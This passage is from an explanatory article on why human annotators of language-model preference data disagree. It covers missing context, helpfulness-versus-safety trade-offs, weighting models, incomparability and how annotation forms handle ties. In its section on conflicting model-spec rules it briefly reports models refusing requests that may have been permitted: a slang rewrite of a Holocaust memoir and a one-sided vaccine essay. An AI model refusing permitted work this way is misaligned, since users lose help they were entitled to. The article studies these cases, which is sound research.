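| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Context raised agreement every time, by 3 to 9 points, but only the largest increase was statistically significant. The measure also gives high scores to random choices. When three people choose between A and B, at least two always match, so random choices would average 75%. If each person also declared a tie one time in ten, the average would be about 69%. Agreement without context was therefore close to what guessing would give, and agreement with context was only a little better.

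That result may understate how much disagreement missing context causes. The researchers matched models adjacent on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, so many responses were probably near-ties however evaluators read the query. In two of the three matchups, giving evaluators the context made ties more common. For Claude and Llama, the share of pairs with a majority for a tie rose from 4% to 18%, although the models had written their responses without the context. Some of the earlier votes may have rested on features that no longer seemed important once evaluators knew what the user needed.

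Agreement was higher, at 77% to 83%, when one response met more of the user's needs than the other. The paper compares this with no-context figures that match those of its automated judges. Compared with the human figures in the table, the gain is about 11 to 13 points. Context doesn't account for all of this gain, because restricting the analysis to these pairs also removes many near-ties. But knowing what a user needs plausibly helps most when only one response provides it.

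Context can settle a vote completely if the pair is designed for it. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write prompts, each with two responses and two contexts that favor different responses. In one example, a student wants an essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response with facts about vitamins should win if the essay is for a nutrition class, and the one about restaurant sales should win if it is for a business competition.

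Without context, the models judging these pairs were right about half the time, as the design guarantees. With a one-sentence criterion, such as a request for nutritional facts, existing models were right 68% to 93% of the time. With a description of the user's situation, they were right 63% to 81% of the time, perhaps because they had to infer the criterion. People who saw the context agreed with the intended answer on 97 of 100 pairs with criteria and 95 of 100 pairs with situations.

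These results show that the same two responses can deserve opposite verdicts in different contexts. They don't measure how many ordinary disagreements come from missing context, because the researchers set out to make the right answer obvious once the context was known. The effects were much smaller when the researchers tested real votes. They had GPT-4 guess a plausible context for each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons from the prompt and the two responses, and the guesses raised nine models' agreement with the human vote by about 1 to 8 percentage points. Some guesses were presumably wrong, so the voters' actual contexts might have raised agreement more.

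More recent work suggests that preferences between answers depend heavily on who the user is. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had language models judge answers to coding problems from the viewpoint of four invented users. GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in only 3% of comparisons when the judges took a beginner's view, but in 91% when they took an advanced programmer's view of the same problems.

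The researchers also rewrote the problems to suit each user. For the beginner, this raised GPT-5.1's win rate from 3% to 77%, while rewording the problems without personalizing them raised it only to 6%. Stereotypes may explain part of this large effect, since a language model playing a beginner could apply a more rigid idea of what beginners want than real beginners would.

### What to tell annotators about an underspecified prompt

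Annotators usually can't ask the original user what they meant, so a project has to decide how annotators should handle a prompt like "Give me a recipe for chips." Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot study to see whether clearer instructions would resolve the disagreements. They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. In one study of television violence, researchers wrote such precise rules that annotators agreed very well, but the annotators put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

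#### Assume a typical user

This is the simplest instruction, and annotators probably do something like it when they have no instruction. But they have to decide who is typical. HelpSteer2's annotators were all based in the United States. If they had labelled the chips pair, most would probably have chosen the thin, crisp kind. The vote would have looked nearly unanimous, even though British users would have got the wrong recipe. The figures of 20% and 22% for underspecification may be too low because people with similar backgrounds can agree about a prompt that would divide a wider group.

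Models' default answers may suit some users better than others. *Contextualized Evaluations* asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate how well GPT-4o's answers would serve different groups. The ratings were highest for people from Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Human ratings correlated fairly well with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53), but only weakly for income (0.28). If annotators also picture users from these groups, their labels will reinforce the pattern.

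There is a further problem when annotators picture different users. In Pitis and colleagues' model, each annotator guesses what the user has in mind and then votes for the response that suits that user. If $p(z)$ is the share of annotators who imagine context $z$, and $\Delta_z$ is the reward margin in that context, the expected share of votes for A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_z p(z)\,\sigma(\Delta_z)$$

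Suppose that response A praises coffee and response B warns about blood pressure. Sixty percent of annotators imagine a healthy user, for whom A is better by 3. The other 40% imagine a user with hypertension, for whom B is better by 6. A then gets about 57% of the votes, and a reward model trained on them would score it about 0.3 higher. But averaged over all the imagined users, B is better by 0.6. The vote favors A because it depends mostly on how many annotators imagine each kind of user, and very little on how much worse the other response would be for that user.

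#### Reward a clarifying question

A project can avoid favoring one group of users over another by telling annotators to prefer responses that ask what the user meant. Without that instruction, annotators who see only the conversation so far can easily rate a clarifying question below an answer, because they can't see what the question would lead to. Zhang (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspects that this is why language models seldom ask. Automated judges may share the bias. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one judge gave clarifying questions an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for answers that covered several readings.

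Zhang proposes simulating the rest of the conversation before choosing the label. If the model responds to the chips prompt with a clarifying question, one simulated user would say they want the thick kind and another the thin kind. The question earns a high rating if the model then gives each user the right recipe. On factual questions with several accepted readings, models trained this way scored 5% higher on a measure of how well their answers matched those expected under the different readings. They could also learn to answer directly when they didn't need to ask.

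A blanket preference for clarifying questions would produce a tiresome assistant. The three models in *Contextualized Evaluations* agreed that more than half of the queries needed further context, but most people who ask how antibiotics work would rather read a decent explanation than first answer nine questions about themselves. An instruction to reward questions should probably apply only when the likely readings of a prompt call for different answers and a wrong guess would waste the user's time or do harm.

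#### Flag the prompt

Annotators could also mark a prompt as underspecified and decline to choose. This keeps arbitrary votes out of the data, but developers still have to decide what to do with the flagged pairs. If they discard them, the model learns only from clear prompts, and its behavior on unclear ones depends on how it generalizes. The main release of HelpSteer2 similarly excludes pairs with high disagreement.

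The flags are better used to decide where to add context. Pitis and colleagues suggest that annotators could spend some of their time describing the missing context instead of ranking responses to an ambiguous prompt. The chips pair would then become two training examples, one for a user in Britain and one for a user in the United States, each with a clear winner. Annotators would have to write more for every flagged prompt, and the assistant would need some way to learn which context applies to a real user.

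Earlier choices can supply some of that information. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo infer descriptions of five invented users from their past preferences, then gave those descriptions to their own model. Descriptions based on two past choices raised the model's average accuracy from 53% to 64%, and those based on 32 raised it to 76%, close to the 80% it reached with the user's full profile. But GPT-4 Turbo had also produced the preferences, and real people are likely to be less consistent.

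Flagging works only if annotators notice that a prompt has more than one reading. An American who has never heard anyone call fries "chips" would see nothing to flag and rate the British recipe much worse. A project could catch some of these cases by recruiting annotators from several countries, or by asking them to flag any pair in which the rejected response seems to answer a different question.

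## Why do annotators split when one response is more helpful and the other safer?

Annotators can agree that the severe wedding diet is more helpful and the gentler plan is safer, but still disagree about which response is better, because they differ in how much safety they would give up for more help.

### The weighting model

A simple model treats an annotator's verdict as a weighted sum. Suppose that everyone scores the severe diet, response A, at 5 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and the gentler plan, response B, at 3 and 5. An annotator who puts weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on safety sees an overall difference between A and B of

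$$w(5-3) + (1-w)(2-5) = 5w - 3$$

The two sides balance at $w = 0.6$. Annotators with a higher weight choose A and those with a lower weight choose B.

If the weights are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9, half the annotators fall on each side of 0.6, so the vote is even. The differences they see range from −1.5 to 1.5 and average zero, but two thirds of the annotators see a difference of more than half a point in either direction, and a third see more than a full point.

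More generally, if A leads by $h$ on helpfulness and B leads by $s$ on safety, the difference is

$$wh - (1-w)s = (h+s)\left(w - \frac{s}{h+s}\right)$$

The balance point, $s/(h+s)$, depends only on the ratio of the two leads, while the strength of annotators' preferences depends on the size of the leads. If both leads shrink to a tenth of their size, the vote stays even, but no annotator sees a difference above 0.15. The pair is then a near-tie, though it still contains a trade-off. If A leads on both attributes instead, everyone chooses A, and the weights affect only how strongly they prefer it.

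| Helpfulness | Safety | Difference, A minus B | Range across annotators | Average | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leads by 2 | B leads by 3 | $5w - 3$ | −1.5 to 1.5 | 0 | 50% |
| A leads by 0.2 | B leads by 0.3 | $0.5w - 0.3$ | −0.15 to 0.15 | 0 | 50% |
| A leads by 2 | A leads by 3 | $3 - w$ | 2.1 to 2.7 | 2.4 | 100% |

The vote on the first pair also depends on who the annotators are. Two thirds choose the severe diet if their weights run from 0.4 to 1.0, but only one third if the weights run from 0.2 to 0.8. A project that happened to recruit slightly more cautious people would therefore get the opposite majority label.

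The model is too simple because it assumes that each person uses the same weight for every prompt. The philosopher Chang argues in the encyclopedia entry *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that values have no fixed order in the abstract. Saving lives matters more than eating well, but an emergency doctor who works 16 hours a day instead of 20 and spends some of the extra time on good meals has not misjudged the two values. Similarly, an annotator could weight safety heavily when the user asks about medicines and lightly when the user asks about chess.

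A fixed weight also implies that enough help can make up for any loss of safety, and some people don't think that way. Chang describes *trumping*, in which any amount of one value is at least as good as any amount of another, and a weaker version in which this holds only above a threshold. An annotator might accept a small risk of a headache for a more effective diet but accept no risk of heart failure, however effective the diet was. On a five-point scale with whole-number scores, a low weight can produce the same choices as the first kind of trumping, though the version with a threshold needs a different formula. Anyone with $w$ below 0.2 always chooses the safer response, since even a lead of 4 on helpfulness can't outweigh a lead of 1 on safety.

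### Refusing and complying

The conflict is most obvious when one response refuses and the other complies. Zhang and colleagues traced many of the split votes in MultiPref to refusals. In one of their examples, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other began to list methods. Another user asked which concepts to build into a video game about overthrowing the U.S. government. One response refused, while the other called the question fascinating and began to discuss the politics, sociology and psychology the design would require.

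Different weights could explain both splits, but so could different scores. An annotator who thinks of the video game as ordinary fiction sees no risk in helping, so they rate the refusal as no safer and face no conflict between the criteria. Another may worry that the game would also serve as a manual, and so rate the refusal as safer. Zhang and colleagues connect disagreement over refusals with earlier research in which judgments of offensive language and social acceptability varied with people's backgrounds and identities. Such differences could affect the scores, the weights or both.

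Annotators also split over pairs in which both responses push back. When a user asked why Latinos are privileged, one response said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression. The other apologized and told the user the assumption was wrong. Neither response is dangerous, so annotators are mostly choosing between tact and directness, or between a *soft* refusal, which still engages with the request, and a *hard* one.

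Refusals can also differ without any conflict between values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wanted to build tools for self-defense. All the OpenAI models tested refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The refusals with suggestions are more helpful and no less safe. In the weighting model, every annotator prefers them except one who cares only about safety, who sees a tie.

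### Accuracy against brevity

Conflicts between attributes don't always involve safety. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had language models write requests that force a choice between two values. In one, the user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a punchy paragraph, with no caveats, saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs.

Suppose that response A writes exactly that, and response B adds a sentence saying that the savings depend on what the company runs. A is briefer and follows the instruction more closely, but B is more accurate. If A scores 5 for brevity and 2 for accuracy, and B scores 4 and 5, the balance point is at a weight of 0.75 on brevity. With weights spread from 0.3 to 0.9 as before, a quarter of annotators choose A. If B instead adds a page of qualifications and scores 1 for brevity, the balance point falls to 0.43 and 79% choose A.

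The vote therefore depends on both what annotators value and how skilfully the responses handle the conflict. A short caveat provides most of the accuracy while adding very little length. Some disagreements that look like clashes of values may arise only because both responses handle the conflict badly, and a better third response would please nearly everyone. Such a response is harder to write for the wedding diet, where no plan can be both safe and fast enough.

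### An undecided annotator may not see a tie

An annotator whose weight is exactly 0.6 regards the two diets as equally good. Another annotator might be unable to choose because they feel that quick weight loss and safety are so different that neither diet is better and the two aren't equal. This is called *incomparability*.

Philosophers use a simple test to distinguish this state from a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. But it doesn't seem to be, so the original careers were apparently not equal. Ruth Chang named this the *small-improvement argument*.

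The same test works on responses. If someone adds a useful note about altitude to one of the two sentences about boiling water, annotators who were indifferent should now choose that one. If someone adds a week of recipes to the gentler diet plan, everyone would agree that the plan has improved. An annotator who considered the two plans equally good should now choose the gentler one, but an annotator who was torn between the user's wishes and the user's health may be just as torn as before.

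The weighting model can represent this if an undecided annotator has a range of weights instead of one. Suppose the range is 0.5 to 0.7. The difference between A and B then runs from −0.5 to 0.5, which leaves the choice open. If the recipes raise B's helpfulness from 3 to 3.5, the difference becomes $4.5w - 3$, which runs from −0.75 to 0.15, so the choice is still open. If they raise it to 4, the difference runs from −1 to −0.2, and B wins at every weight in the range.

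#### What the test establishes

Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that two things can be *on a par*, a fourth way to compare besides better, worse and equally good. If so, the two diets may be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Chang's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither is more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be equally creative. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to someone hopeless. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor. Chang thinks one small step in the series can't turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo. A similar series could run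 from a starvation diet, which is clearly worse than the gentler plan, up to the severe diet in response A. Other philosophers dispute Chang's assumption about small steps.

A simpler reply, which Chang attributes to Donald Regan, is that the annotator is uncertain. One diet is better or the two are equal, but the annotator doesn't know which. This easily explains why the improvement didn't settle the choice. Suppose an annotator thinks either plan is equally likely to be better, and their uncertainty about the difference has a standard deviation of one point. Adding recipes worth 0.2 points to the gentler plan raises the chance that it is better from 50% to only 58%. The annotator would reasonably remain undecided even though they could see that the recipes helped.

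Another reply is that "better overall" may be vague. It may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and counting hairs won't settle whether a borderline man is bald. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the test can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. The range of weights fits the vague reading well. It may not fit Chang's reading, because she argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that representing value by intervals is incompatible with two things being on a par.

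An annotation project doesn't need to resolve this, but the readings differ in practice. If annotators are uncertain, more information should help, and a doctor's estimate of the risks of losing 15 pounds in three weeks would settle many votes. If the plans are on a par, a perfectly informed annotator could still choose either one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Wlodek Rabinowicz on which two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. On that account, five annotators can choose the severe diet and five the gentler plan without any of them being mistaken.

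The small-improvement test has to be run on one annotator at a time, because a divided group can produce the same result when nobody in it is undecided. In the earlier group, with weights from 0.3 to 0.9, adding the recipes raises B's helpfulness to 3.5, which moves the balance point from 0.6 to 0.67 and cuts A's share of the vote from 50% to 39%. Most people vote as they did before, because a few recipes aren't enough to overturn their preference. Researchers who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the responses were incomparable.

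### How datasets have dealt with the conflict

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has separate collections for helpfulness and harmlessness. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what the two words meant. Anthropic hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful for the effort as a smaller, more closely checked dataset.

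Separate collections make the choice somewhat easier for annotators, since each comparison has one main aim. But a developer who trains one model on both collections must still decide how much of each to use, and that ratio partly serves the same purpose as $w$. Individual comparisons also still involved trade-offs. Buyl and colleagues found that "be helpful" was among the principles that lost most often in the harmlessness collection, as the collection's focus would suggest, but it didn't lose every time.

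OpenAI controlled the annotators more closely. According to Buyl and colleagues, it used four criteria to select them, including agreement with its own researchers. In the weighting model, this narrows the spread of weights. If the researchers' weight is 0.75 and the company hires only people with weights between 0.65 and 0.85, every annotator chooses the severe diet. Agreement on that pair rises from 50% to 100% because the company has hired nobody who would choose the other response.

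Anthropic's later method, *Constitutional AI*, replaces many of the human judgments with those of a language model that follows written principles. According to the company, the model compares two responses using one principle drawn from the list. If three principles out of ten favor the severe diet, seven favor the gentler plan and each is equally likely to be drawn, the gentler plan wins about 70% of the time, however strongly each principle favors its side. The developer in effect sets the weights by choosing which principles to include, so two overlapping principles about safety count safety twice.

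In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from a group at Peking University, annotators compare the two responses in each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety. They also check each response against 19 categories of harm, and a response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. In the safety comparison, a safe response always ranks above an unsafe one. If neither response is helpful, the pair counts as invalid. The group also publishes a version with one overall label for each pair.

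Buyl and colleagues used both versions to test whether the overall labels are closer to the helpfulness labels or the safety labels. From each set of labels, they inferred a ranking of 21 principles, such as "avoid harm" and "be helpful". In the overall ranking, 25.6% of principle pairs were in the opposite order from the helpfulness ranking, and 32.1% were in the opposite order from the safety ranking. They take this as a sign that the overall labels put helpfulness first, but the evidence is thin because each figure has a standard error of about 4 points.

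### What separate ratings gain

Rating helpfulness and safety separately shows when the two favor different responses, even if annotators never choose an overall winner. Separate ratings also show whether annotators disagree about a fact, such as how dangerous a diet is, or about how much that fact matters.

Ratings and overall votes together can also narrow down each person's weight. An annotator who chooses the severe diet has a weight above 0.6. If the same person also chooses a response rated 1 point lower on helpfulness but 3 points higher on safety, their weight is below 0.75. A few more such votes would narrow the range further or show that no single weight fits. In that case, the person may use different weights for different topics or may be less consistent than assumed in the model.

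Narrower questions may also be easier to answer. Buyl and colleagues argue that an annotator needs less discretion to judge which response gives less help with illegal activity than to judge which is "safer". They concede that some discretion remains. For instance, people can disagree about whether a response endorses cruelty.

The drawback is that the developer then has to decide how to combine the scores. At $w = 0.5$ the gentler plan wins by half a point, and at $w = 0.7$ the severe diet wins. Because the annotators are evenly divided, either choice overrules half of them every time a similar pair comes up. The developer could instead choose the most helpful response that meets a minimum safety score, but would still have to set that minimum, and the severe diet meets a minimum of 2 but not 3.

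This transfer is probably an improvement, provided that the developer admits to it. Outsiders can read and criticize a written weight. If annotators apply their own weights, nobody has chosen the policy, and it can change whenever the project hires new people. On the other hand, the developer may have commercial reasons to favor helpfulness, and the annotators may have a better idea of what ordinary users would accept.

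Buyl and colleagues compare an annotator's discretion to that of a judge, who also has to weigh conflicting principles. But courts develop precedents slowly, through cases that allow for review and correction, whereas a developer can train a model that repeats an annotator's unexplained choice in millions of conversations. The researchers call for datasets that record these choices and the reasons for them.

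### When principles agree, conflict or have nothing to add

Buyl and colleagues measured how much annotators are left to decide for themselves by comparing human labels with 21 principles from *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project that gathered principles from users. They used GPT-4o to label which response in each preference pair better followed each principle, or whether neither clearly did. The results fall into three cases.

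- **Consensus.** At least one principle favors a response, and none favors the other. In an emergency, "911" beats "You should call the emergency telephone number."
- **Conflict.** At least one principle favors each response. "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, while "See a doctor" does more to refer the user to an expert.
- **Indifference.** No principle favors either response.

Conflict occurred in about 15 to 20% of pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, and the rest showed consensus or indifference. These rates depend heavily on the list of principles, because under the paper's definitions adding a principle can create a conflict but never remove one. They also depend on GPT-4o, which labeled each principle irrelevant or undecided for more than half the pairs.

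In one real example of conflicting criteria, a user with no work experience wanted to invent some for a résumé and get a job as a lawyer. One response asked whether the résumé was bad because the user hadn't done the things it claimed. The other offered to help fix it. "Prioritize common good" and "avoid professional advice" favored the first response, while "be helpful" and "be non-threatening" favored the second. The human annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the first response, and DeepSeek-V3 chose the second.

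#### Labels that go against the consensus

When the principles reached a consensus, human labels also went against it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF's overall labels. Buyl and colleagues call these decisions arbitrary, which seems too harsh because a consensus can mean that one principle favors a response and twenty others favor neither. Some of these labels are surely mistakes, but an annotator who prefers a useful answer over one that merely avoids sounding like professional advice may be using good judgment. GPT-4o could also have misread the responses, or the annotator could have relied on a principle that isn't on the list.

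GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time. According to the paper, this rate is not very informative because GPT-4o supplied the judgments that made up the consensus.

#### How people and models rank the principles

Where principles conflict, the researchers counted how often each one ended up on the winning side. They then gave each principle $c$ a priority $w_c$, chosen so that the chance of $c$ prevailing over another principle $c'$ is as close as possible to

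$$\sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of responses. Unlike the weighting model, it does not account for how much better each response does on the principle it follows.

Judging by their labels in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and the lowest to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. The three commercial models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, mostly ranked supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views highest. DeepSeek-V3 ranked helpfulness higher than the other two did.

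The table shows the percentage of principle pairs that each system put in the opposite order from the human ranking. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs. The standard errors range from about 3 to 8 points.

| System | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained from Llama-3 8B | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model trained from Mistral-7B | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 71.2% | 51.9% |
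| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The reward models learned the human priorities fairly well, but the rankings of the language models trained with them stayed about as far from the human one as before training. Buyl and colleagues suggest that RLHF may fail to pass on how people weigh principles. Another possible explanation is that they tested the language models by asking which of two responses was better, whereas RLHF had trained them to write responses. A small model can learn to write more cautiously without becoming a better judge. Llama-3 8B went against the consensus of principles in about two thirds of HH-RLHF cases, which is worse than guessing and suggests it had trouble with the task itself.

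The human ranking also pools everyone who labelled the data, so it doesn't show individual annotators' priorities. The annotators could equally be people with firm and opposing priorities, although the paper treats them as one annotator who uses discretion freely.

### When the written rules conflict

A developer can try to settle these conflicts in advance by writing rules. OpenAI's *model spec*, for example, is a long document that describes how its models should behave. These rules can also conflict, and according to *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on the difference between language models' stated and revealed preferences, annotators and training algorithms must then use a good deal of discretion to resolve the conflicts.

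Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such conflicts. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. They also added versions in which the user leaned towards one of the values. After filtering, more than 410,000 requests remained. Twelve models answered them, and another model scored how far each answer favored or opposed each value, from 0 to 6. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

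The researchers then gave three models the full text of OpenAI's spec and had them judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied. A majority of the judges found all five answers non-compliant for 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and for 5.1% in a sample on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with each other. Some of these cases involved a direct contradiction in the spec. Under the spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid causing harm, so when a user requests risky information with a possible research use, a model can violate the spec whether it answers or refuses.

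Even where all five models failed, a sixth might have found an acceptable answer. When the models disagreed strongly, at least one answer still passed about 95% of the time, so most of these conflicts evidently had a solution that the judges would accept.

The judges often disagreed about what the spec required (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42). Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of answers, compared with about 36% for the other two. In one case, a user wanted to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model declined out of respect for the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved because the spec lets an assistant push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet objected because the spec lets users transform text that belongs to them. The researchers checked such disagreements and attributed most of them to different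 interpretations rather than carelessness.

Worked examples in the rules should help, but people can disagree about which new cases resemble them. In one example in OpenAI's spec, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralizing. All the OpenAI models in the study refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang, Sleight and colleagues consider inconsistent with that example. One could defend the refusals on the grounds that a tobacco company's business plan can be entirely truthful, whereas the vaccine essay would have to mislead its readers. The example shows that moral disapproval alone is a poor reason to refuse, but not how much weight to give accuracy when a user asks for one side of an argument.

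## What does a "tie" or "no preference" answer tell us?

An annotator may call two sentences about boiling water a tie because they see no meaningful difference between them. Another may see a big difference between two diet plans but call them a tie because they can't decide whether faster results justify the extra risk. If the form has only one button for "no winner", both will press it, and the record won't show whether someone didn't care or cared a lot but couldn't decide.

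### Five reasons to call a tie

| What the annotator means | Example | What would produce a clear verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Two correct sentences about the boiling point of water | A small improvement to either one |
| Equally bad | Two algorithms, neither of which solves the user's problem | A response that works |
| Cannot tell | A layperson compares two proofs, one with a subtle error | An expert |
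| Cannot compare | One diet is more effective, the other is safer, and the annotator is torn | A rule about priorities |
| Does not matter | One response adds Fahrenheit for a user who only needs Celsius | Perhaps nothing worth paying for |

Standard reward models cannot distinguish two equally good responses from two equally bad ones, because the reward margin is zero in both cases. "Both bad" is a judgment about absolute quality, and a developer who converts it to an ordinary tie discards that information.

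"Cannot tell" is also risky because one response may really be better. If a developer treats a layperson's tie as equality, the reward model will be trained to score a flawed proof as highly as a sound one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, found signs that ordinary voters miss such differences. They had two graduate students relabel some of the site's comparisons, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. The students favored GPT-4-Turbo over the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 89.4% and 86.9% of cases, compared with 81.2% for the site's visitors. The researchers attribute most of the extra disagreement between visitors and students to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Some of the visitors' ties probably have the same causes.

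### What real forms let annotators say

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used an early and influential design that treated "equal" and "can't compare" as different answers. People could pick the better of two short video clips, call them equal, or say that they couldn't compare them. An "equal" answer became a training label that gave each clip half the probability. The researchers dropped the pairs that people couldn't compare.

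Chatbot Arena gives undecided visitors two buttons, "tie" and "both are bad". Visitors can also keep chatting with both models until one does better. This probably turns some near-ties into wins, though the vote then covers the whole conversation, not just the first answers.

Annotators for *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, could choose "Both good", "Both bad" or "Incomprehensible prompt". They had instructions to use tie labels "sparingly, only if you really can't decide". That wording brings back some of the confusion that the separate options remove, because "Both good" is also the closest available answer for someone who can't decide between two decent responses.

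NVIDIA's preference datasets don't have a tie option. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gave annotators six graded choices, three for each response, plus "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. Under the guidelines, annotators should prefer the shorter of two responses that are otherwise tied, and use their own judgment if the lengths are the same. The guidelines also recommend "slightly better" for differences that are a matter of personal preference. A "slightly better" label can therefore record a small gap in quality, a difference of taste, or a tie the annotator broke by length.

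*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the same seven options and removed any pair that even one annotator had called invalid. Annotators could also flag and skip a task, for example if it required fluency in another language or knowledge of recent events. This catches some cases of "cannot tell" before anyone votes. They had to skip requests for unsafe content or for medical, legal or financial advice, so the wedding diet pair might never have reached a vote.

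| Project | Equally good | Equally bad | Unable to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | "Equal" | "Equal" | "Cannot compare" |
| Chatbot Arena | "Tie" | "Both are bad" | "Tie", or keep chatting |
| MultiPref | "Tie" | "Tie" | "Tie" |
| *Aya Model* | "Both good" | "Both bad" | "Incomprehensible prompt", if the prompt is at fault |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Pick the shorter | "Neither response is valid" | Skip the task |
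| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Pick one anyway | "Neither response is valid" | Flag the task |

None of these forms has a separate answer for "does not matter" or for an annotator who understands both responses and is torn between them.

The NVIDIA datasets also contain ties, although their annotators could not choose that answer. Both projects keep the three most similar votes on each pair, average them and round to a whole number. Two votes for "response 1 is slightly better" and one for "response 2 is slightly better" therefore become 0, which the HelpSteer3 release writes as "A = B". Neither project trains reward models on these pairs, so HelpSteer2 discarded 22% of its preference data as too close.

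### The case for making people choose

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out the tie option to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and to make annotators look harder for small differences. Their reasoning is plausible, since a tie is the easiest answer when two long responses both look fine. But they didn't collect a second set of labels with a tie option, so we can't tell from their data whether annotators read more closely without one.

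There is also a statistical argument against offering "no preference", an option that people who compare images or sounds have long disputed, according to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017). The guide simulates observers who give that answer whenever the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. Across 10,000 simulated experiments, the option made the results more precise but also made real differences look smaller than they were. Analysts can correct for this if they measure how readily people answer "no preference" when shown two identical items. The guide's software doesn't make this correction, so the guide advises users not to offer the option.

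Experiments show that language models used as judges sometimes answer "tie" when they could have identified the output people prefer. In *GenArena* (2026), a benchmark for image generation, the judge's accuracy on pairs where people had seen a difference was 54.9% with a tie option and 83.9% under forced choice. This comparison favors forced choice, though, because it excludes the pairs that people called ties, which a forced-choice judge always gets wrong.

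The format of the question also affects how often a judge reports a tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses one at a time from 0 to 100, and about two thirds of pairs received equal scores. When it compared two responses directly, it called only 3.9% of pairs a tie. For 3,662 pairs, the scores were equal but the reference answer favored one response. In the direct comparison, GPT-5 picked a winner for nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that a judge would call the pair a tie. Human annotators may behave differently, but the same caution applies to human datasets in which researchers infer ties from equal ratings.

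### When a forced vote is worth having

Forcing undecided annotators to choose adds information if they still tend to pick the better response, and noise if they pick at random. A short calculation shows how strong this tendency has to be.

Suppose a share $t$ of annotators would call a tie, and the rest favor the better side by a win-rate margin of $\delta$. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, the overall margin shrinks to $(1-t)\delta$. But half-votes also vary less than full votes, so the project needs only $1/(1-t)$ times as many annotators as it would with no ties. If undecided annotators must pick a side and choose at random, the margin shrinks by the same amount but the noise doesn't fall, so the project needs $1/(1-t)^2$ times as many.

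Now suppose that the undecided favor the better side by a smaller margin $\varepsilon$ when they have to choose. The overall margin under forced choice is then

$$(1-t)\delta + t\varepsilon$$

Forced choice needs fewer annotators than a tie option if $\varepsilon$ is more than about half of $\delta$. The table uses Lee's rule for the number of votes, with a fifth of annotators undecided and the rest split 60 to 40.

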